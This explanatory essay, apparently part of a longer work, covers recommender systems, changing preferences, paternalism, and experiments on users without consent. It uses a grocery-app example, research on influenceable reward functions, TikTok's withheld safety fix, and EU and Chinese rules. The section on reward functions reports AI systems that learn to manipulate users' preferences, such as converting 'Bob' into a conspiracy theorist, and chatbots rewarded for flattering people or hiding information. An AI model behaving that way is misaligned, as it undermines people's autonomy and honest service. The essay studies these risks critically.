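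This principle helps with the reverse of the household's problem, in which people reject whatever they choose. Bykvist's example is someone who would prefer to be single if they married, and to be married if they stayed single. A test based on later approval would reject both options, but one of the lives may still feel better to the person leading it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* concludes that a person's preference between two lives doesn't determine which one is better for them.

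Pettigrew instead treats a person as a group of selves with different values. Someone making a decision acts for the whole group, much as a government acts for its citizens. The value of a path is

w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + …,

where u₁ is how much the first self on that path values it, w₁ is the weight that the chooser gives that self, and so on. The weights add up to 1. Pettigrew works through two cases, giving the present self a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4.

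| | Value of staying child-free | Value of being a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

People who stay child-free keep their original values. In the happy case, adopting is therefore worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying child-free. In the unhappy case, adopting is worth 99, compared with 120 for staying child-free. The unhappy parent would prefer parenthood both before and after adopting, but would value life as a whole far less afterwards.

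The verdict in the happy case depends heavily on the numbers. Pettigrew first presents the nudge to adopt as seemingly illegitimate, but it counts as legitimate under his own method. With the same weights, it would count as illegitimate if the future parent valued parenthood at less than 24 instead of 128.

For the household, these weights give spinach ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 7 = 4 and soup ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 7 = 6.25. Soup scores higher with any positive weight on the present self, because both paths end at a rating of 7 and soup starts higher. If the household would come to rate spinach 9 instead of 7, spinach would score higher as long as the present self had less than 40% of the weight.

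Pettigrew argues that people must normally give each of their selves some weight, and perhaps more to a self that made sacrifices or will feel the decision most. Beyond that, they are free to favour the selves they identify with. An app could try to infer these weights from what people say and their past choices, but many people have never decided how much their future selves should count.

The calculation also assumes that each self means the same thing by a 7. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, would raise her literary standards by writing a novel and then find the novel disappointing. If a month of fresh vegetables made the household judge food more harshly, its 7 for spinach might reflect more enjoyment than the soup eater's 7 for soup, and soup would then have a smaller lead or none.

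### When the reward itself can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem in the mathematics used to train AI systems. In a standard Markov decision process, a system in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Its aim is to make the total reward as large as possible. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the reward becomes

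R_θ(s, a, s′).

The designer has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach. The household's problem is ambiguous because the household would choose a year of soup now, but a year of spinach once it was eating spinach.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob now wants never to see such content, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would always want to see it. Most people would favor the original Bob's preference. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. The household's ratings could likewise come from someone who dislikes their first month of smoking, then comes to love cigarettes and loses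 interest in food, so a rule based only on the ratings must treat spinach and cigarettes the same way.

### How training can reward influence or lock preferences in

Common training methods determine which θ is used, even if nobody has decided which it should be. Recommenders trained to maximize total engagement score each step by the person's reaction at that moment. Showing Bob conspiracy content loses 100 points at first, when he hates it, and gains 100 at every later step, when he loves it. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after changing to the second. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average reward afterward would be higher than any the system could achieve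 without it.

Another approach is to learn what someone wants at the start and then train the system to provide it. This can lock in their preferences, even though it seems to remove any reason to influence them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he changes his mind. Retraining may not help, because by then he may say he wants to stay as he is.

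Serving people's initial preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he led it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

Chatbot training often relies on people's judgements after reading a response, which roughly corresponds to serving their final preferences. This can reward a chatbot for flattering people or hiding information from them. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. For an assistant trained to maximize her later satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

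Shortening systems' planning horizons is only a partial remedy. It rules out slow forms of influence and reduces the incentive for others, but it also makes systems ignore long-term harm. For example, a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count. The table applies them to a made-up version of the household's problem, in which the app plans a year of dinners one month at a time. Each month earns the rating that the relevant self gives that month's food. Without the app, the household would keep eating soup. The last column shows what happens if a month of spinach raises its rating to 9 instead of 7.

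| Notion | Whose ratings count | Choice in the example | Choice if spinach reaches 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The household's at the start of each month | Soup, 83 to 80 | Spinach, 102 to 83 |
| Final reward | The household's at the end of the year | Tie, 84 each | Spinach, 108 to 84 |
| Initial reward | The household's now | Soup | Soup |
| Natural shifts reward | Those it would have had without the app | Soup | Soup |
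| Constrained real-time reward | The household's each month, but the app must not alter how its tastes develop | Soup | Soup |
| Myopic reward | The household's this month, with no planning ahead | Soup | Soup |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All of them | Soup | Soup |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, lets a system influence people only if every self they could become would find the result at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off. The household's present self would object to even one month of spinach, so the app has to leave things as they are.

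The five notions that select soup in both columns do so because the household started with soup. If a promotion had already given the household a month of free spinach, and it would have kept buying spinach on its own, all five would select spinach. When a household has never had access to vegetables, these notions preserve the effects of that lack of access.

The first two notions have the opposite fault. With spinach at 9, they justify putting the household through a month it doesn't want because it will be easier to please afterwards, and the same reasoning would justify converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Designers therefore have to choose between doing only what is clearly welcome, which may be very little, and making value judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

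*Constructive Alignment*, a more recent paper by Kanwal and Tran, proposes regulating how preferences develop instead of picking one set to satisfy. They want changes to be coherent, empowering, grounded in accurate beliefs, free of manipulation, and endorsed on reflection by the people who undergo them. These conditions would probably rule out Bob's conversion, but both of the household's paths could meet them.

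Their idea that preferences come in layers is more helpful. People have immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values, which can conflict. The ratings for soup and spinach reflect immediate wants. If the household also has a goal of eating better, and keeps that goal whichever food it gets used to, the app has a reason to send spinach that doesn't depend on what it has already sent. If the goal changes with the diet too, the same problem applies to the goal.

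### Counting information but not conditioning

One middle position is to accept changes in preference that come from learning about an option and ignore those that come from getting used to it. Sobel's defence of informed preferences suggests a position like this. Suppose the household rates spinach 5 after one well-cooked plate, and the rest of the rise to 7 comes from habit. The household already knew what soup was like, so the fall in soup's rating doesn't count. The informed ratings are then 6 for soup and 5 for spinach, and the app should send soup. It should send spinach only if information explains more than three of the four points spinach gained.

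The app could measure this by asking for a rating after the first few plates and again at the end of the month. But people may need practice to notice what is good about a food, just as a new listener may need several hearings to follow a piece of music. So it isn't obvious whether the later enjoyment comes from perceiving the food more accurately or from conditioning.

Learning is also hardest to tell apart from conditioning when options are unfamiliar, and exploration is meant for unfamiliar options. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people often come to value an option more because they chose it. According to that research, this happens mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, and is partly due to learning and inference.

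### Requiring approval before and after

A second middle position is to act only if people would approve both beforehand and afterwards. In the example, the household would get soup under this rule, because its present self rejects the spinach diet, while both its present self and the later soup eater approve of soup. The rule would have protected Bob, but it would also have left a household with an adaptive preference in its existing situation. It can also permit a bad choice, since Pettigrew's unhappy parent would approve of adopting both before and after doing so.

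The rule becomes less restrictive if the app asks about a trial instead of a permanent diet. A household that rates spinach 3 may still agree to a month of it, out of curiosity or because it suspects it has been missing something. But a household that agrees only to find out what spinach is like hasn't necessarily agreed to end up liking soup less, so the app would need to mention that possibility when it asks.

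### Keeping the choice reversible

The app could also make sure that the household can go back. If a month of soup always returns the ratings to 7 and 2, a month of spinach does no permanent harm. The household loses 3 points during the spinach month, because it eats spinach, which it rates 3 at the start, instead of soup, which it rates 6. It loses another 3 when it goes back to soup, which it then rates 4 instead of 7. The household therefore loses at most 6 points from the trial.

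Being able to reverse a change protects people who regret it, but after a month of spinach the household will prefer spinach and have no wish to go back. Giving it the option to return therefore won't show whether the change was good. Some changes can't be undone, and a taste built up over years may take years to fade.

Being able to switch back is more useful if the app plans the return in advance as a test. Among similar households that agree to take part, it could give half spinach first and the other half soup first. Both groups would then alternate between the two foods for a few weeks before rating them again. If the two groups' ratings end up similar, they are a better basis for choosing than the original ratings or those given straight after a month of spinach.

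If the two halves still disagree, their tastes depend on which food they had first, and the app can't learn which to serve by collecting more data of this kind. It could keep both foods on its first page and let each household choose. It also shouldn't treat a high rating as proof that it chose well, since it would have got a high rating whichever food it served.

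## Paternalism, consent and who bears the cost

If the app puts both foods on its first page, the household can choose between them, but it never asked to see spinach. Someone at the company decided to show it. Whether that decision is paternalistic depends partly on the reason for it. Under the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition, a paternalist interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent because he or she believes it will be good for them.

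So an app that promotes spinach because it has a higher profit margin isn't paternalistic, though it may be doing something worse. An app that shows spinach to one household to learn what to recommend to others isn't paternalistic either. But it disadvantages that household for other people's benefit, which raises the questions of whether the household agreed and how much it loses.

### From adding an option to removing one

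Suppose the designers do act for the household's own good. They could go about it in several ways.

| What the app does | What the household can still do | Paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds spinach to the catalogue | Everything it could do before | No |
| Shows spinach on the first page | Scroll past it | Barely |
| Offers a voucher for spinach | Turn it down | Slightly, if the household would rather have had cash |
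| Secretly ranks spinach above soup | Find soup, if it keeps looking | Yes |
| Stops selling soup | Shop elsewhere, if it can | Yes |

Even an added option can be unwelcome. Dworkin has argued that more choice can bring new pressure and blame. For example, once the app sells spinach, a relative may criticize the parents for buying soup. Vouchers are harder to classify, because a family that gets $10 for vegetables may reasonably ask why it couldn't decide how to spend the money. If the payment is very large, a family that is short of money may feel unable to refuse it.

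The sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform fall somewhere between showing and ranking, because the platform raised the reminder clips' scores to get people to go to bed.

Secrecy matters separately from how much an intervention limits people. Customers can complain or leave if the app announces that it will stop selling soup, but if it quietly moves soup to the fourth page, they may eat less of it without having a chance to object.

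### Whether a ranking can be neutral

*Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) defends gentle steering with the example of a cafeteria. The food has to go in some order, and the order affects what people eat, so the manager can't avoid influencing them. The app is in the same position. Alphabetical order would put crisps above soup and spinach, while ranking by past purchases would favour whatever the old shop sold. If the app has to steer people anyway, it may as well steer them towards something good.

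Hausman and Welch (2010), in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, reply that an organized effort to shape people's choices can be disrespectful even if something else would have shaped them anyway. Designers don't need to justify putting foods in some order, but if they pick the order to change what people eat, they need a reason they could give to those people.

The designers might move spinach up the page to serve the household's own tastes, because nobody ever offered the household any and their estimate of how much it likes spinach is unreliable. They might also do it because they think the household should eat more vegetables. What they do after a fair trial shows which reason they had. If the household eats several well-cooked spinach dinners and doesn't want more, designers who only wanted better data will stop promoting spinach, but those who wanted to improve the household's diet will continue.

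### Working out a change with the person

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader proposes a way to question people's preferences without dismissing their reasons. She is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably change after reflecting on them and experiencing better conditions. An outsider can suspect that a preference fits this description, but has to check with the person who holds it.

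Khader rejects the assumption that such people can't think for themselves. A woman who eats less so that her husband and sons can eat more may believe that she deserves less, or she may have worked out that she can't risk losing her husband's support. Telling her that she deserves more won't help if the problem is that she has no income of her own. Khader wants outsiders to find out what a preference does for the person and then work out any change with her, without coercion.

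An app that took this approach would ask the household why it keeps buying soup. If the household says that soup lasts for months and the children always eat it, small packs of frozen spinach might help more than a higher place on the page.

One objection is that any standard of flourishing lets outsiders decide how other people should live. *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo, 2016) proposes judging the options a person had instead of the preference they ended up with. For the household, it would be enough to know that the shop sold no fresh vegetables, without judging whether soup is a good dinner.

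Khader's approach also depends on long conversations, which a development worker can have with thirty women but a platform's staff can't have with a billion users. A chatbot could hold that many conversations, but the company running it would have its own reasons for wanting people to change their minds. Khader's standard also covers only basic flourishing, so it doesn't help with matters of taste, such as whether to recommend jazz to someone.

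### Encounters nobody chose

Sunstein defends unchosen exposure on other grounds in *#Republic* (2017). People walking through a city come across protests, posters and strangers they didn't set out to find. Sunstein thinks a democracy needs an online equivalent, because citizens who see only what they choose will have few shared experiences and won't understand people who disagree with them. His argument rests mainly on what democracy needs, so it isn't strictly paternalistic. It also doesn't apply to foods such as spinach, because a poor diet doesn't threaten democracy.

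Exposure that people didn't choose can backfire. Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, paid Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that shared messages from the other political side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative, while Democrats showed no clear change. By contrast, the Fox viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN became more moderate. Hours of news coverage may affect people differently from a stream of political messages, so the general case for exposure isn't enough to decide what a feed should contain.

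A feed also differs from a street in who arranges the encounters, because one company selects all the speakers on a feed, while the many speakers on a street decide for themselves to turn up. The company could give up that power by choosing at random, but Kuaishou's users watched far less of randomly chosen videos than of normal recommendations.

### Experimenting on people who didn't agree

Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, argue that autonomous experimentation creates risks that debates about online research had largely overlooked. A bandit algorithm chooses its own experiments and may run millions a day, so no researcher writes a plan for each one that a review board could read. *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018) gives the example of advertising systems that try different adverts on individuals and learn from their clicks. It argues that people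 lose autonomy when algorithms manipulate the information they see.

In 2012 Facebook changed the share of positive and negative posts in the feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week to see whether emotions spread. Many people were angry when they found out. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) concludes from the controversy that some users may object to any experiment, however careful the researchers are.

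Researchers who don't ask for consent often say that asking would ruin the experiment. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which tested a learning system for fighting abuse on a social network, gives two reasons. People might act differently if they knew about the study, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused. The project's reviewers decided that the network's terms of service told users enough. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) makes a similar argument for not asking consent in an experiment that inflated the popularity figures of real software packages, and adds that the potential harms were small and brief.

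These arguments are reasonable for a download counter but weaker for a grocery app, because a household that knows the app is testing its interest in spinach can still find out whether it likes spinach. Accepting terms of service is also poor evidence of consent, since few people read them.

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) suggests that if individual consent is impossible, researchers could seek a community's consent, publish a notice or ask an independent board for a waiver. *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) recommends checking whether a less risky design, such as a smaller sample, would give the same answer.

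### When the comparison group bears the cost

An experiment can also harm the people who are kept on the old version of a system. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a confidential company document that Bloomberg obtained. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful content. But it kept about 15 million Americans, 10% of its US users, on the old version for up to a year to find out whether the safer feed was less "sticky".

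The comparison group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles, and almost 10% broke its rules. One case can't show whether the new version would have saved him. Reddick (2026) reports in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* that two US senators have asked the company why it put minors in such groups.

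*TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep "the original experience" during tests. The company denied that this makes the platform less safe for them and said most companies test new features this way.

That is true, and many experiments on exploration also used a comparison group. Such a group is easiest to justify when nobody knows which version is better for users, a condition medical researchers call equipoise. If the document is accurate, TikTok made the change because it expected users to be safer, but it didn't know how much viewing time it would lose. In that case, the comparison group bore a risk to answer a question about the company's interests.

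New York's lawsuit also alleges that TikTok gave non-working versions of safety tools to thousands of people, including children, who had tried to turn the tools on. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, identifies one as "Algo Refresh", which is supposed to reset a user's recommendations. If the allegation is true, these people had clearly said what they wanted, and TikTok used their requests to select them for an experiment.

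### Why a failed trial costs a poor household more

An exploring system can place the burden of exploration on the people least able to bear it, even if nobody intends that. Suppose the app needs 100 trials of spinach and can learn equally well from rich or poor households. Poor households spend less, so each trial loses the company $1 in sales with a poor household and $2 with a rich one. An algorithm that minimizes lost sales will run all 100 trials on poor households, because that loses $100, while splitting the trials equally would lose $150.

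But the household's own loss is greater when it has less to spend. With the utility function that Bryan and colleagues used for Bangladeshi farm workers, a survival level of $40 of food a week and σ set to 2, wasting a $4 dinner lowers utility 78 times as much for a household with $60 a week to spend as for one with $200.

In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) study how groups could share the burden of exploration. They show that policies that minimize total regret can be arbitrarily unfair to some groups. Their alternative balances how much each group's regret falls compared with learning alone, and they prove that this increases total regret by only a limited amount. But if regret measures only lost sales, balancing it won't account for other harms to users, such as a missed meal.

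Compensation is often affordable. In the earlier two-option example, later customers could together expect to gain about 500 times what the first customer gave up. But a refund comes too late to save a family's dinner, so it would be better to send the spinach free on top of the normal order. A refund also can't make up for an allergic reaction or a month of distressing videos.

A cap on how many trials each household gets would stop the app from using the same people repeatedly. With 100,000 customers, a limit of one trial a month would hardly slow learning about common tastes. But if only 200 customers live far from a supermarket, the app would get at most 200 trials a month from the group it has the least data on. It could run more trials with those households if they agreed.

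Disclosure could be as simple as a label stating that the app can't predict whether the household will like spinach. This might put some people off, but it could also improve the data. In Komiyama and Noda's simulations, a navigation app that disclosed its uncertainty learned more from drivers' choices. A label doesn't make a bad dinner less unpleasant, but it lets people decide whether to risk one.

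An opt-out protects people who can't take that risk, but it can recreate the original gap in the data. Suppose the poorest customers make up 20% of the total, and 60% of them opt out, while only 10% of everyone else does. The poorest customers then make up 10% of the remaining participants. The app can give their responses more weight, but this works only if the poor customers who stay are similar to those who opt out. Making trials free would give fewer of them a reason to opt out.

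### Letting people steer

A system can let people tell it what to explore instead of guessing. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this on Instagram and Facebook. A language model reads a user's recent activity and lists interests in plain words, such as "reality TV". The user can delete an interest or add a new one, such as "painting", and the system stores these edits separately so that later guesses can't override them. It then searches for matching videos and temporarily ranks them higher.

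When 393 users checked 7,261 of the listed interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being personally interested in it, and another 29% had been passing interests. So about one in twenty of the checked interests came from viewing that didn't reflect a personal interest.

People's edits to their interests changed what Instagram showed them. On the day users added new interests, Instagram showed the average user a matching video for 79.6% of those interests. In a randomized test, turning off all the features that respond to added interests lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points.

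People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. A system that relied on viewing time to learn preferences could infer that people didn't want what they had asked for. Guo and colleagues didn't randomize this comparison, so the matching videos may have been a worse fit.

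The 88.5% figure doesn't count missing interests. The system lists an inferred interest only if at least three events in the user's history support it. A list for the household might contain soup, pizza and crisps, which would be 100% accurate but would repeat everything the old shop had imposed. The household can add spinach only if it knows about spinach and thinks to add it.

However, they can ask for surprises. The household could request one unfamiliar food a week, costing up to $2 and containing no nuts. It would have agreed to the exploration without having to know which foods to ask for. The slider on MovieLens gave users similar control over variety.

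The drawback is that people may set the amount too low. Players of the fruit game grew too pessimistic about the fruits they hadn't tried, and people who expect to dislike everything new won't ask for it. A small default amount of exploration, with a clear label, free trials and an easy way to turn it off, seems easier to defend than either secret exploration or none. The default is still mildly paternalistic if it is meant to improve people's diets, but they can see it and refuse it.

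### What the law requires

European law mostly regulates the harm that repetition can do. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more users interact with one type of content, the more of it they get. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

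Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials said they had deliberately focused on videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They found TikTok's tools for varying the feed ineffective and said the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission wants recommendations to depend on what users say they want instead of how long they watch.

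In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". The company can still contest the evidence. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its global annual turnover.

The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their recommenders and take effective steps against them. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok doesn't say in its risk report how much repetition its system allows. TikTok cites figures on removals of rule-breaking videos as evidence that the risk is under control, but these can't show whether someone is getting a fifth permitted video on the same sad theme.

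In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) argues that feeds based on stated preferences should be the default, not a setting hidden among the user options. That would help someone trying to escape a run of distressing videos, but it would do less for someone whose stated preferences reflect what they have already seen, unless the feed also included unfamiliar content.

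The Act already requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which is automated analysis of a person's data to predict things like their interests. In that version, a person's past choices don't affect what they see next, but the Act doesn't require the recommendations to be varied. A list of best-sellers would qualify, and Netflix's researchers estimated that showing everyone the most popular titles would make viewing much more concentrated.

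China regulates variety more directly. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users switch off personalized recommendations and delete the labels used to target them. They also encourage companies to break up runs of similar content. In November 2024, regulators began a campaign in which they told platforms to make recommendations more diverse and prevent "information cocoons", Sunstein's term for feeds in which people hear only what they choose.

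But the same rules require algorithms to promote "mainstream values", so the state influences what the added variety contains. A feed in Beijing could meet the diversity requirement with cookery, football and opera while the government still blocked the foreign news that students in Chen and Yang's experiment had come to value.
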